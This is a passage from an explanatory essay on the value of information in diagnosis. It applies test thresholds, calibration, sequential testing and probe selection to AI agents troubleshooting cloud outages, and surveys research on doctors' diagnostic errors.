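*Dichotomous tests* (2018), a teaching chapter on tests with two possible results, gives accuracy figures for a bedside flu test. Among 233 children in hospital with fever or respiratory symptoms, the test was positive in 14 of the 18 who had flu and 5 of the 215 who did not. Suppose, for illustration, that treatment spares a child with flu 20 hours of illness, that its side effects are as bad as 5 hours of illness for a child without flu, and that the test is as unpleasant as half an hour of illness. The treatment threshold is then 5/25, or 20%, the testing threshold is about 4%, and the test-treatment threshold is about 47%.

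The children's average probability of flu was 18/233, or 7.7%, so the doctor should test. Treating only the 19 who test positive saves 14 × 20 = 280 hours among those with flu and loses 5 × 5 = 25 hours among those without. Testing takes another 116.5 hours, which leaves a net saving of 138.5 hours. Treating all 233 would do more harm than good. If only 2% of such children had flu, a positive test would still change the decision, but positive results would be too infrequent to justify testing. If a child's whole family had flu and her probability were 60%, a negative result would lower it only to 25%, still above the treatment threshold, so the doctor should treat her without testing.

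The same test can therefore be worth running for one patient but not for another. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies the method to feverish patients in rural Burkina Faso and compares the two thresholds with the probability of malaria in each age group and season. *Dichotomous tests* describes a mistake doctors make when they ignore the probability of disease before the test. A quick urine test detects about 80% of urinary infections, so many doctors conclude that a negative result leaves a 20% chance of infection and always order a slower laboratory culture. For a two-month-old boy whose risk before the test was 40%, a negative result leaves a 13.5% chance, and the culture may be justified. For a boy whose risk was 2%, it leaves about 0.5%, so the laboratory would have to run more than 200 cultures to find one infection.

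### When the probabilities are wrong

An investigator's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often she is right, so that 80% of the answers she gives with 80% confidence are correct. An agent might say it is 98% sure that demand rose but be right only half the time, with a lost cache causing the other outages. By its own estimate, if it adds servers at once, the outage will last 10 + 0.02 × 50 = 11 minutes on average, so even perfect information could save it only 1 minute. It will therefore reject every probe that takes 2 minutes, which would be correct if its 98% were accurate. Its outages will actually last 35 minutes on average, 19.25 more than if it had read the hit rate and acted on it.

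Even if the agent were forced to read the hit rate first, it would still add servers. It starts from odds of 1 to 49 on a lost cache, and a falling hit rate multiplies these by 9.5, which raises the probability to only 16%. The outage now lasts 37 minutes on average, because the probe takes time without changing what the agent does. An agent like this will seem to cling to an early guess despite contrary evidence, one of the errors that researchers counted in the trajectories, even if it updates its beliefs correctly.

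It is better to correct the agent's stated confidence before doing the calculation. If a team's records show that the agent was right only half the time when it claimed 98% confidence, the team can enter 50% instead. The calculation then favors running the probe and acting on its result. This correction works only if the past incidents resemble the present one.

Underconfidence also lengthens outages, though by less than overconfidence does in this example. An agent that puts the probability of a lost cache at 50% when it is really 98% will read the hit rate and act on it. Its outages will last 14.55 minutes on average, compared with 11 if it had salvaged the cache at once.

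The probabilities that describe the probe can be wrong too. On a server as crowded as Huang and Liu's, where 11 of 12 surges ended with a low hit rate, an investigator who trusts the 10% figure expects an outage of 15.75 minutes but gets one of about 36 minutes on average. Picking a repair at random would be slightly better, at 35 minutes. Gogleva and colleagues' tests suggest that agents are prone to this kind of mistake.

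### When the true cause is not on the list

Every figure so far assumes that demand and the cache are the only possible causes. In the LessWrong post *value of information four examples*, a graduate student in operations research remarks that decision analysis tends to assume a "small world", where the model is complete and unbiased. The student adds that finding career options is probably harder than choosing among them. Raiffa and Schlaifer acknowledge a similar limit, leaving it to the decision maker's intuition to choose which courses of action deserve analysis.

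Suppose a faulty router causes 20% of these outages by losing some of the replies, so that customers' programs report errors and resend their requests. Higher demand and a lost cache each cause 40%. When the router is at fault, replacing it leaves 10 minutes of outage, and either of the other repairs leaves 60. An investigator who doesn't think of the router will still gain from reading the hit rate, but her outages will last 25 minutes on average instead of the 15.75 she expects.

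Leaving the router off her list does more harm when she chooses what to check. Checking the router's error counter takes 2 minutes and, in this illustration, settles whether the router is at fault. Acting at once takes 40 minutes on average, and checking the counter first takes 32, so the check saves 8 minutes. But the counter would be clean under either cause on her list, so she calculates that the check can't change her action. She will skip it for the same reason that she rightly declines to reread the graph.

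In the extreme case, an agent thinks of only one cause, so no result can change its action and every probe looks worthless to it. Palcuie's account of Claude going straight from the graph to "add servers" would fit either this kind of agent or an overconfident one, and the talk doesn't include enough information to tell which it was.

An investigator can detect a missing cause by checking how probable the evidence is under each listed cause, as well as the ratio of those probabilities. Suppose the hit rate holds steady and no new sessions are arriving. If the number of sessions stays flat in 95% of lost-cache outages and 5% of surges, and the two readings are otherwise independent, the probability of seeing both is 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% if the servers lost their cache and 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% if demand rose. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so an investigator with only these two hypotheses will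 stay at even odds and may conclude that the evidence is uninformative. But neither cause would often produce this combination. If she had reserved 20% for "something else" and guessed that such cases would produce this combination half the time, the probability of something else would now be 73%. Both the 20% and the half are guesses, but leaving them out sets the probability of an unlisted cause to zero.

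### When the losses are wrong

At even odds, reading the hit rate is still the right choice even if the estimated losses are far off. If the wrong repair takes D minutes longer than the right one, the probe saves 0.425 × D − 2 minutes, which is positive whenever D is more than about 4.7. The investigator assumed D was 50, so the probe would still have saved a little time if she had overestimated it tenfold.

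The limits of the range are more sensitive. If the wrong repair takes only 5 minutes longer, the hit rate is worth reading only when the probability of a lost cache is between 48% and 53%. If salvaging a cache that was never lost does enough extra damage to leave 120 minutes of outage instead of 60, the range shifts upward, to between 22% and 96%. Damage that no later repair can undo makes a wrong repair even worse and needs separate treatment.

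Raiffa and Schlaifer complain that most statisticians treat .05 and .95 with "superstitious awe" instead of working out how certain the decision requires them to be. A harness that tells an agent to act as soon as it is 95% sure has the same fault. In the cache case with the original losses, an investigator who is 93% sure should already have started the repair, but with the extra damage she should read the hit rate first.

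## How to choose the next probe and when to stop

An investigation usually takes several probes, and each result changes how much the next probe is worth. The first reading of the cache hit rate saved the investigator 19.25 minutes. If that reading shows a fall, a second independent probe that is just as accurate and quick would save her little more than a second.

### The one-step rule

The simplest policy is to repeat the earlier calculation before each probe. The investigator works out the net value of every available probe, runs the one with the highest value, and updates her probabilities. When no probe has a positive net value, she stops and takes the best action.

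Hwang and Won (2026), in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, tested this rule on simulated devices that accept only certain settings. A language model proposes one correction to a faulty description of the device, and the controller also keeps the other corrections that fit the observations. In one task, a backup that always works costs 8. A test costing 1 has a 27.8% chance of a result that lowers the expected remaining cost to 3.41, and otherwise the backup remains the best choice. The test's expected saving is 0.278 × (8 − 3.41) = 1.28, which exceeds its cost by 0.28, so the controller runs it. The result was favorable, and the total cost was 4.25.

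The rule can fail when neither of two signals helps alone but together they identify the right repair. In Wang and colleagues' currency incident, the program's label didn't match the one that Kubernetes required. Suppose each label is equally likely to be "production" or "test". If the two differ, the investigator should correct the program's label. If they match, the program has hung and she should restart it. The right repair again leaves 10 minutes of outage, the wrong one leaves 60, and reading each label takes 2 minutes.

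| What she reads before acting | Average outage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 minutes |
| The required label only | 37 minutes |
| The program's label only | 37 minutes |
| Both labels | 14 minutes |

Reading only one label leaves her at even odds, so each reading has a net value of −2 minutes under the one-step rule, and she would stop. Looking two steps ahead would save her 21 minutes.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveEvidence*, measure how two pieces of evidence interact:

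interaction = value of both − value of one alone − value of the other alone + value of neither

The labels have an interaction of 25 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +25 minutes, before subtracting the time spent reading them. Reading the same hit rate twice gives 21.25 − 21.25 − 21.25 + 0 = −21.25 minutes, because the repeat adds nothing. The one-step rule may stop too early when the interaction is positive, and adding up the values of separate probes overstates their combined value when it is negative.

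Some useful questions, such as which time zone a log uses, reveal nothing about the cause but show where to look. Sengupta (2026) studied artificial tasks of this kind in *Depth or Description?* and proposes scoring each question by what it reveals about the whole hidden situation, not only about the final answer. In a task with four possible pairs of labels, reading either label rules out two pairs, so both readings score well under this scoring.

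The method depends on what the description of the situation includes. Sengupta proves this with a puzzle much like the label example, in which the agent may ask only two questions. If the description also includes an irrelevant fact with four possible values, that fact looks more informative than either label, so the agent asks about it. With one question left, the agent can't learn both labels, and its gain falls to zero.

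### Finding the faulty part

de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, describe a program called the General Diagnostic Engine, which chooses measurements for troubleshooting circuits. Their example has three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, each of which should output 6. Adder A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both should output 12. A1's output is 10 and A2's is 12. The program then works through these steps:

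1. **Find the conflicts.** A conflict is a set of parts that can't all be working. A1, M1 and M2 form one, because together they would have produced 12. A1, M1, M3 and A2 form another. If A1 and M1 worked, M2 must have output 4, and A2 would then have shown 10.
2. **List the candidates.** A candidate is a set of faulty parts that accounts for every conflict. The smallest are A1 alone, M1 alone, A2 with M2, and M2 with M3.
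3. **Weigh them.** If each part independently has a 1% chance of failing, A1 alone and M1 alone each have a probability of 47.8%.
4. **Choose a measurement.** For each point in the circuit, the program calculates how uncertain it would still be, on average, after measuring there. It picks the point that leaves the least uncertainty.
5. **Update and repeat** until one candidate is probable enough.

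The program measures uncertainty by *entropy*:

entropy = −sum over candidates of p × log₂ p

The entropy of the candidate probabilities is 0 when one candidate is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. Here it is a little over 1 bit. M1's output should read 4 if M1 is broken and 6 if A1 is, so measuring it removes most of the uncertainty. Measuring the output of M2 or M3 removes almost none, because it should read 6 under either leading candidate.

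The same calculation explains why engineers often start in the middle of a chain. Suppose one of 16 services in a row is at fault, each is equally likely to be the one, and a check at any point shows whether the fault lies before or after it. Halving the remaining chain with each check finds the fault in 4 checks, while working along from one end takes 8.4 on average.

De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when a candidate diagnosis's probability approaches a threshold such as 90%, and raising the threshold if a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. In their example circuit, a reading of 6 at M1's output raises the probability that A1 is faulty to 94.2%, so an engineer using the 90% threshold would stop and replace A1. But the circuit actually has a rare double fault in M2 and A2, whose errors cancel at A2's output. Two further measurements raise the probability of that diagnosis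 to 97%.

The program needs a description of how the parts connect and what each should do. It also assumes that parts fail independently, that measuring changes nothing and that faults don't come and go. In cloud services, faults often do come and go, and agents rarely have a complete map of how the services connect.

### Ordering the repairs

When checking a part is hard, an engineer can try a repair and see whether the system recovers. In *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty*, Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1994) choose the order of repairs by dividing the probability that each part is faulty by the cost of repairing it, then starting with the highest ratio. They developed this rule further in a 1995 article.

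| Suspect | Probability | Repair cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.2 | 5 | 0.04 |

She always pays for the first repair, and pays for each later one only if the earlier ones failed:

- most probable first (A, B, C): 10 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 12.5
- cheapest first (B, C, A): 3 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 11.5
- highest ratio first (B, A, C): 3 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 11.0

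Comparing two neighbouring repairs shows why the ratio works. Doing A before B saves the cost of B whenever A is the cause, an expected saving of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Doing B before A saves the cost of A whenever B is the cause, an expected saving of 0.3 × 10 = 3. So B should go first. The same comparison determines the order of every pair.

The rule guarantees the cheapest order only if exactly one part is faulty, the cost of each repair doesn't depend on the other repairs, and the engineer learns nothing between repairs except whether the system works. Two repairs that require the same restart violate the cost condition. If there may be several faults, Heckerman and colleagues recalculate after each step the probability that a repair will restore the system. This worked well in their tests but doesn't guarantee the cheapest order.

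They also allow for other observations, but calculate as if the engineer could make only one more before she starts repairing. Suppose a check costing 1 shows for certain whether A is faulty. If it is, she pays 10 to repair it. If it isn't, B's probability rises to 0.6 and C's to 0.4, and repairing them in that order costs 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 on average. The expected total is 1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.5, less than the 11.0 expected without the check, so she should check first. After each observation or repair she repeats the comparison, discarding any earlier reading that the repair may have changed.

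### When the most informative probe is the wrong one

Reducing uncertainty as fast as possible makes sense if every diagnosis calls for a different repair, as when each broken part needs replacing, but it can mislead if several diagnoses lead to the same action.

Suppose a patient has a 45% chance of one bacterial infection, a 45% chance of another that responds to the same antibiotic, and a 10% chance of a fungal infection that needs a different drug. The wrong drug prolongs the illness by 50 hours. One test shows whether the patient has the first bacterial infection, and another shows whether the infection is fungal.

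| Test | Expected fall in entropy | Expected illness avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the first bacterial infection? | 0.99 bits | 0 hours |
| Is it fungal? | 0.47 bits | 5 hours |

If the test for the first bacterium is negative, the probability of a fungal infection rises only to 18%, so the doctor still gives the antibiotic. The test for fungus is less than half as informative, but it is the only one that can change the treatment.

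*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that the most informative choice can have an arbitrarily small fraction of the best choice's value, even when both take the same resources. As a safeguard, *From Answers to Policies* (2026) recommends recording, for each probe, which possible result would change the next action. If no result would, the probe can be worth running only in combination with other probes.

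Choosing probes by information often works well. Hwang and Won compared it with choosing by expected savings over a series of tasks on the same device. Expected savings did better when the controller gave extra weight to the language model's repair, but the advantage came from only two devices. Information did better when the controller treated all compatible repairs as equally likely. The one-step calculation of savings doesn't fully account for details that don't matter for the present task but can matter for the next one.

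### Wald's stopping rule

An investigator who can repeat a cheap observation needs to know when she has enough of them. The statistician Abraham Wald answered this for two hypotheses in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). She multiplies together the likelihood ratios of her observations and stops when the product crosses one of two boundaries:

upper boundary = (1 − β) / α

lower boundary = β / (1 − α)

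Here α is the accepted chance of choosing the first hypothesis when the second is true, and β is the accepted chance of the opposite mistake. With both at 5%, the boundaries are 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 and 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19. Any series of observations that reaches the upper boundary is at least 19 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, so if the second is true, the observations will reach that boundary at most about one time in 19.

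Suppose the investigator samples failing requests at random and checks whether each belongs to a conversation that was open before the outage. If the servers lost their cache, 80% do, compared with 40% if demand rose. The likelihood ratio of cache loss to increased demand is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 for a request from an old conversation and 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3 for a request from a new one.

| Request | Conversation | Product of the ratios |
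|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | 2 |
| 2 | Old | 4 |
| 3 | New | 1.3 |
| 4 | Old | 2.7 |
| 5 | Old | 5.3 |
| 6 | Old | 10.7 |
| 7 | Old | 21.3: stop, lost cache |

Three new conversations at the start would have taken the product to 1/27 and ended the test in favor of higher demand. On average, she needs about nine requests if the servers lost their cache and about eight if demand rose. If she fixed the number in advance, she would need 17 to keep both error rates below 5%. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

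The test does not account for the starting odds. If the odds of a lost cache were 1 to 4 beforehand, a product of 19 raises them only to 19 to 4, or 83%. An investigator with reliable starting odds should therefore begin from those. The 5% should also be based on the losses, as the thresholds for a single probe are. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) applies Wald-type boundaries to language models, querying them one after another until the evidence makes an error unlikely enough.

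### Ten alerts from one fault

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the observations are independent given the cause. Suppose ten services wait on the same database, and all ten raise an alert when it slows down. An agent is deciding whether a surge in demand or a failing disk slowed the database, and it judges a slow-service alert twice as probable in a surge. If it treats the alerts as independent, the combined ratio is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which takes it from even odds to 99.9% for a surge. It would have crossed Wald's boundary at the fifth alert.

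But once the database is slow, the other nine services will raise alerts whatever slowed it. Their ratios are therefore 1, so the combined ratio is 2 and the agent should be 67% sure. The correct calculation uses the probability of each alert under each cause *given the alerts already seen*. Ten alerts from services that share a database are still good evidence that the trouble is in the database, but their number is little evidence of what slowed it.

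Alert floods are common in large systems. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (2022) describes one at Huawei Cloud that produced 2,751 alerts in one morning. Experienced engineers traced some of the database alerts to a storage alert because the database relies on that storage and those alerts came right after the storage alert.

Alerts can also overlap only partly. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give the standard formula for *k* reports whose errors follow a normal distribution with equal variance and correlation ρ:

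equivalent number of independent reports = k / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

At a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are worth 1.8 independent ones, and at 0.9 they are worth 1.1.

Shao and colleagues tested whether language models make this correction when the prompt states how strongly the reports depend on each other. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three exact copies as about 2.9 reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave partly overlapping reports almost exactly the right weight. An instruction to count each source only once helped Haiku when the reports were copies but hurt it when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction on independent reports, which made them discard good evidence and become less accurate.

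An agent in a real outage usually isn't told how its alerts depend on each other. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule that uses only the reports can be right both when they are copies and when they are independent. The agent therefore also needs information about where its alerts come from, such as a map of which service calls which. The same applies when several agents vote on a cause. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that agents sharing a model family or an upstream tool may supply much less independent information than the same number of unrelated agents would.

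### Planning several probes ahead

A perfect planner would consider every series of probes, every result each could return and the best action at the end. Sengupta estimates that looking *k* steps ahead takes computation roughly proportional to (number of probes × results per probe)ᵏ. Wang and colleagues saved about 600 command outputs for each shop incident. Even if each command had only two possible results, looking three steps ahead would involve about 1,200³, or 1.7 billion, branches. In Heckerman and colleagues' setting, five parts and three observations produce a decision tree with nearly 340,000 endpoints.

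Practical systems therefore approximate:

- **Look one step ahead.** The agent in *Value of Information* follows the one-step rule. When questions were expensive, it scored up to 1.36 utility points higher than the best hand-tuned alternative.
- **Follow one line of questions.** Sengupta's planner tries every first question but then follows a single simple policy to the end. On one set of tasks it came within 0.003 points of an exact three-step search, using about a twelfth of the computation.
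- **Skip calculations that can't change the choice.** Hu and colleagues' controller computed 19.6 interactions per decision instead of 191.4, and chose the same action as the full calculation 99.2% of the time.
- **Rank by information and cost.** *GraphDx* (2026), a system for medical diagnosis, divides an estimate of each test's information by its cost. This is fast, but it can favor tests that don't affect treatment. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) guards against part of this problem by stopping when no remaining test is likely to shift the diagnosis meaningfully.
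- **Train the model to plan.** Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, rewarded models for informative questions in the game Twenty Questions, counting information gained in later turns too. The models improved at the game and also on a benchmark of clinical conversations.

A deeper search can do worse than a shallower one if it runs out of time. Sengupta's original three-step planner fell back on a one-step choice when it couldn't finish, and on one task it scored 38 points below a two-step planner. Finishing the two-step search first and keeping its answer as the fallback removed the loss.

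All of these methods depend on the probabilities they receive. Sengupta found that probabilities learned from one language model's answers did not carry over to another unless the planner allowed for the difference. Estimates from a model's own token probabilities were only as useful as a few labelled examples, so even a short record of past incidents with known causes may be just as useful.

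## What research on doctors' diagnostic errors shows

Like AI agents, doctors choose what evidence to gather and when to stop, and researchers have studied doctors' mistakes for far longer than agents'. Much of the later debate about doctors' diagnostic errors goes back to a collection of 100 cases.

### One hundred errors in internal medicine

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) drew its cases from three sources: autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospitals' own quality reviews, and doctors' voluntary reports. Ninety of the cases involved an injury, and 33 of those patients died. The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed everything that contributed to each error.

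The researchers found nobody at fault in seven cases. In the other 93, they counted 548 contributing factors, almost six per case. System factors, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, played a part in 65 cases. Cognitive factors, meaning mistakes in a doctor's thinking, played a part in 74. These add up to 139, so 46 of the 93 cases must have had both.

Doctors made most of their cognitive mistakes when putting the findings together. The most common single cause was *premature closure*, which the researchers define as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. They rarely blamed a lack of knowledge.

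Because the collection contains only errors, it can't show how often doctors stop at their first diagnosis and are right. If they usually stop there, many errors would involve premature closure even if stopping were a sensible habit. The reviewers also knew how each case had ended, which can make a missed clue look more obvious than it was at the time. A commentary published by AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, warns of this hindsight bias.

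In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 347 admissions from a random sample of patients at five Swiss hospitals and found a diagnostic error in 52 (15%). In 40 of the 52, the doctors had considered the correct diagnosis late or not at all. In 31 they had not ordered a necessary test in time, and in 26 they had given too much weight to another diagnosis.

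Even this count depends on judgment. Two doctors read every record separately, and both found an error in only 18 cases. They disagreed on 48 others, and after discussion the team classified 32 of those as errors.

### Anchoring, availability and premature closure

*Anchoring* means holding on to a first impression and adjusting it too little as evidence arrives. One of Marx and colleagues' patients had a fever and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The doctors diagnosed a common skin infection and suspected a blood clot in the lung. When the patient's blood pressure fell during the night, they attributed the drop to the clot. But the skin was changing, and the pain was out of proportion to what they could see. By morning the patient needed emergency surgery for necrotizing fasciitis, an infection that rapidly destroys tissue.

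*Availability bias* means judging a diagnosis too likely because it comes easily to mind. A doctor who has seen ten patients with flu that week may assume the eleventh patient's fever is flu and overlook the stiff neck that points to meningitis. The habit is often useful, because a disease the doctor has just seen ten times is more common that week. Palcuie's memory of earlier cache failures helps him in the same way.

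In *premature closure*, doctors stop looking for other diagnoses too soon. Another of Marx and colleagues' patients had a history of large blood clots, and her doctors had paused her blood thinner. Three days later she felt a sharp pain on breathing in, and her oxygen level dropped. As she got worse, the doctors suspected pneumonia. An X-ray showed no sign of it, but they chose to watch and wait. Later that day she fainted, and a scan found clots in both lungs. The X-ray had made pneumonia less likely, and her history already suggested clots.

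### Confidence and probability

A doctor who is too sure of a diagnosis has little reason to look further. *Bold and Wrong*, from the malpractice insurer CRICO, describes an experiment on diagnostic confidence that Meyer and colleagues published in 2013. They gave 118 US internists four written cases, two easier and two harder, and revealed each in stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general tests, and the decisive test. After each stage, the doctors named up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

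In one study, doctors correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If 6.4 means a 64% chance of being right, their confidence on the harder cases was about 11 times their actual accuracy. The more confident doctors requested fewer additional tests. On harder cases, the doctors requested more reference material but generally not more tests or consultations.

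*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports a later experiment in which internal medicine residents, doctors still in specialist training, rated the cases they got wrong as more complex and put more effort into them. They wanted extra help in 68% of those cases and in 59% of the cases they got right, a difference small enough to be chance. Whether they wanted help was therefore a poor guide to whether they needed it.

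Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 primary care practitioners, just over half of them residents, about four common situations. Each person estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative result. The table shows the median estimate, followed by the range an expert panel drew from the research literature.

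| Suspected disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

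Every median is too high. Morgan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the estimates before the test, and the pneumonia figures fit this explanation. A positive X-ray has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, which raises 80% to 91%, close to the 95% that the practitioners gave. With the exercise test, however, they treated weak evidence as strong. Its likelihood ratio is at most about 2.7, which would raise their starting estimate of 10% to about 23%, but they said 70%. After a clear mammogram, the typical practitioner made the opposite mistake and didn't lower the estimate at all.

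One question included all the numbers needed to work out the chance that a person who tests positive has a disease. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test detects every case but is also positive in 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people tested, 1 has the disease and about 50 test positive without it. The correct answer is therefore about 2%, but the median answer was 95%.

### Counting the harm

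Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, estimate that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. They started from three groups of dangerous disease, which together produce about 13.7 million new cases a year: vascular events such as strokes, infections and cancers. They then estimated how often doctors miss or delay each diagnosis and how often serious harm follows, which came to 4.4% of cases on average. Finally they scaled up, because these three groups account for 75.8% of serious harm from diagnostic errors:

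13.7 million × 0.044 / 0.758 ≈ 795,000

The study's least reliable figure is its rate of serious harm per error. *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, an editorial published with the study (Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber, 2023), traces this rate to five studies that together found 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors, or 30.8%. Two of the five asked doctors to recall an error, and doctors probably remember the harmful ones best. Two others selected records using warning signs that also make harm more likely. The fifth used voluntary incident reports and probably underestimated the harm. The five studies don't show how many patients would have done well with the right diagnosis, so Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues prefer to say that errors *contributed* to the harm.

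The main estimate also counts secondary diagnoses, such as a stroke in a patient admitted for something else, as if missing them were equally dangerous. Newman-Toker and colleagues' more cautious analysis excludes these diagnoses and gives 549,000. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues consider about half a million more accurate, and still call the problem large. A separate estimate of up to 350,000 deaths and disabilities a year from errors in US emergency departments met similar criticism. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* notes that that estimate's most important figures came from only three studies.

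### Biased thinking or missing knowledge

Most researchers accept that doctors think in two ways. System 1 is fast recognition of familiar patterns, and System 2 is slow, deliberate reasoning through the evidence. Researchers disagree about why the combination sometimes produces a wrong diagnosis.

One side, which includes the emergency physician Pat Croskerry, traces many errors to intuitive (System 1) thinking. In *Cognitive debiasing 1* (2013), Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede argue that fatigue, lack of sleep and overload make biases more likely. In all the remedies they discuss, the doctor deliberately steps back from a first intuition and checks it by analysis. Graber and colleagues' finding that faulty knowledge was uncommon supports this view. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), a reply to the other side, defends teaching doctors about bias.

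Norman, Monteiro and colleagues make the other camp's main case in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016). They conclude that both kinds of thinking produce errors. Experimenters can induce biases, especially availability bias, but nobody has established how many real errors those biases cause. In their view, teaching doctors to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, while helping them reorganise what they know has small but consistent benefits.

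Reviews of past cases can't decide the matter, because the same mistake fits both accounts. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* reports that the 2005 study put only about 3% of its errors down to knowledge, and gives an example of an error that counted as faulty reasoning. A doctor diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a high white-cell count. The patient had a bone marrow disease, and the count had been high and stable all along. This may be a doctor who gave one finding too much weight, or one who didn't know how to read it in such a patient. (It is also the error of an agent that never compares an incident with a healthy baseline.)

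*Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting* examined 181 diagnostic errors in malpractice claims and found failures of judgment in 79% and failures of knowledge in 48%. The cases differ from those in the 2005 study, but the gap between 3% and 48% probably also reflects how the reviewers defined a failure of knowledge.

Experiments can better separate the effects of bias and lack of knowledge. *Specific Disease Knowledge* reports one in which residents first worked on cases of certain diseases and then diagnosed new patients who looked similar but had something else. Residents who knew which findings distinguish the similar diseases were less likely to misdiagnose these patients. Bias and lack of knowledge are therefore not fully separate causes, since a doctor who can't tell two diseases apart will struggle to correct a misleading first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*,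 a 2026 review, concludes that the two contribute to a similar degree.

### Trials of slowing down, suggestions and second opinions

In a 2014 trial, *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues tested whether slowing down prevents errors. They told one group of residents to work quickly and another to be slow and thorough. The second group took longer, but both got about 45% of the cases right.

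This is good evidence against a general instruction to be careful, but weaker evidence against Croskerry's position, because volunteers reading cases are not exhausted or interrupted, and "be thorough" doesn't tell a doctor what to check. Ely, Graber and Croskerry proposed more specific help in a 2011 article on checklists. A general checklist makes the doctor pause and reconsider, while one for a particular complaint lists the diagnoses the doctor must not miss. They expected both kinds to help most in familiar situations, where doctors tend to be overconfident.

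Giving doctors a list of possible diagnoses doesn't necessarily change how they investigate. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, 248 family physicians diagnosed written cases, some with early suggestions from a decision aid and some without. They requested about four further pieces of information in both conditions. Afterwards, they changed their initial diagnosis in 15% of the cases with suggestions and 19% of those without. Their average certainty in the initial diagnosis rose slightly in both conditions. Some of the doctors who kept their initial diagnosis were right to do so.

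Pooling opinions has produced a larger effect. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) combined the diagnoses that doctors had given independently for the same online cases. Single doctors were right 62.5% of the time, and groups of nine were right 85.6% of the time. An ordinary second opinion may not be independent, since the second doctor often reads the first one's diagnosis before seeing the patient.

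Researchers disagree about whether training doctors to recognise cognitive biases works. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025), a lesson for new emergency doctors, describes the research as mixed but leaning towards a benefit, whereas Norman and colleagues call such training ineffective. According to Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues, the question remains open because few studies of any intervention are of high quality, most took place at one site and many were small. The most defensible reading is that specific knowledge and independent opinions help, but reminders to think harder have not yet been shown to help.

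### Too much testing

Newman-Toker and colleagues counted only missed and delayed diagnoses, so their total leaves out harm caused by testing, such as harm from false positives. If a healthy person takes 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A doctor who overestimates the probability of disease will believe the false positive. AHRQ points out in a brief on probability that the patient may then receive the wrong diagnosis and the doctor may stop looking for the right one.

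In Morgan and colleagues' urinary scenario, a 65-year-old man who comes in about his arthritis mentions that his urine smells, but he has no pain or difficulty urinating. Bacteria can live in the bladder without causing illness, so even after a positive culture, his chance of infection is at most 8.3%. Yet 71% of the practitioners would have given him antibiotics. For such a patient, the simplest way to avoid this mistake is not to order the culture.

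A test can also turn up an *incidental finding*, an abnormality that the doctor wasn't looking for and that may be harmless. Somebody then has to decide whether to pursue it, and each further test can uncover another. Hickner, a physician writing in a family medicine journal, describes how one test led to the next for an 85-year-old man until a liver biopsy caused bleeding that nearly killed him. He suggests that doctors ask before each test whether the result will help them make better decisions, which is an informal way to judge the value of information.

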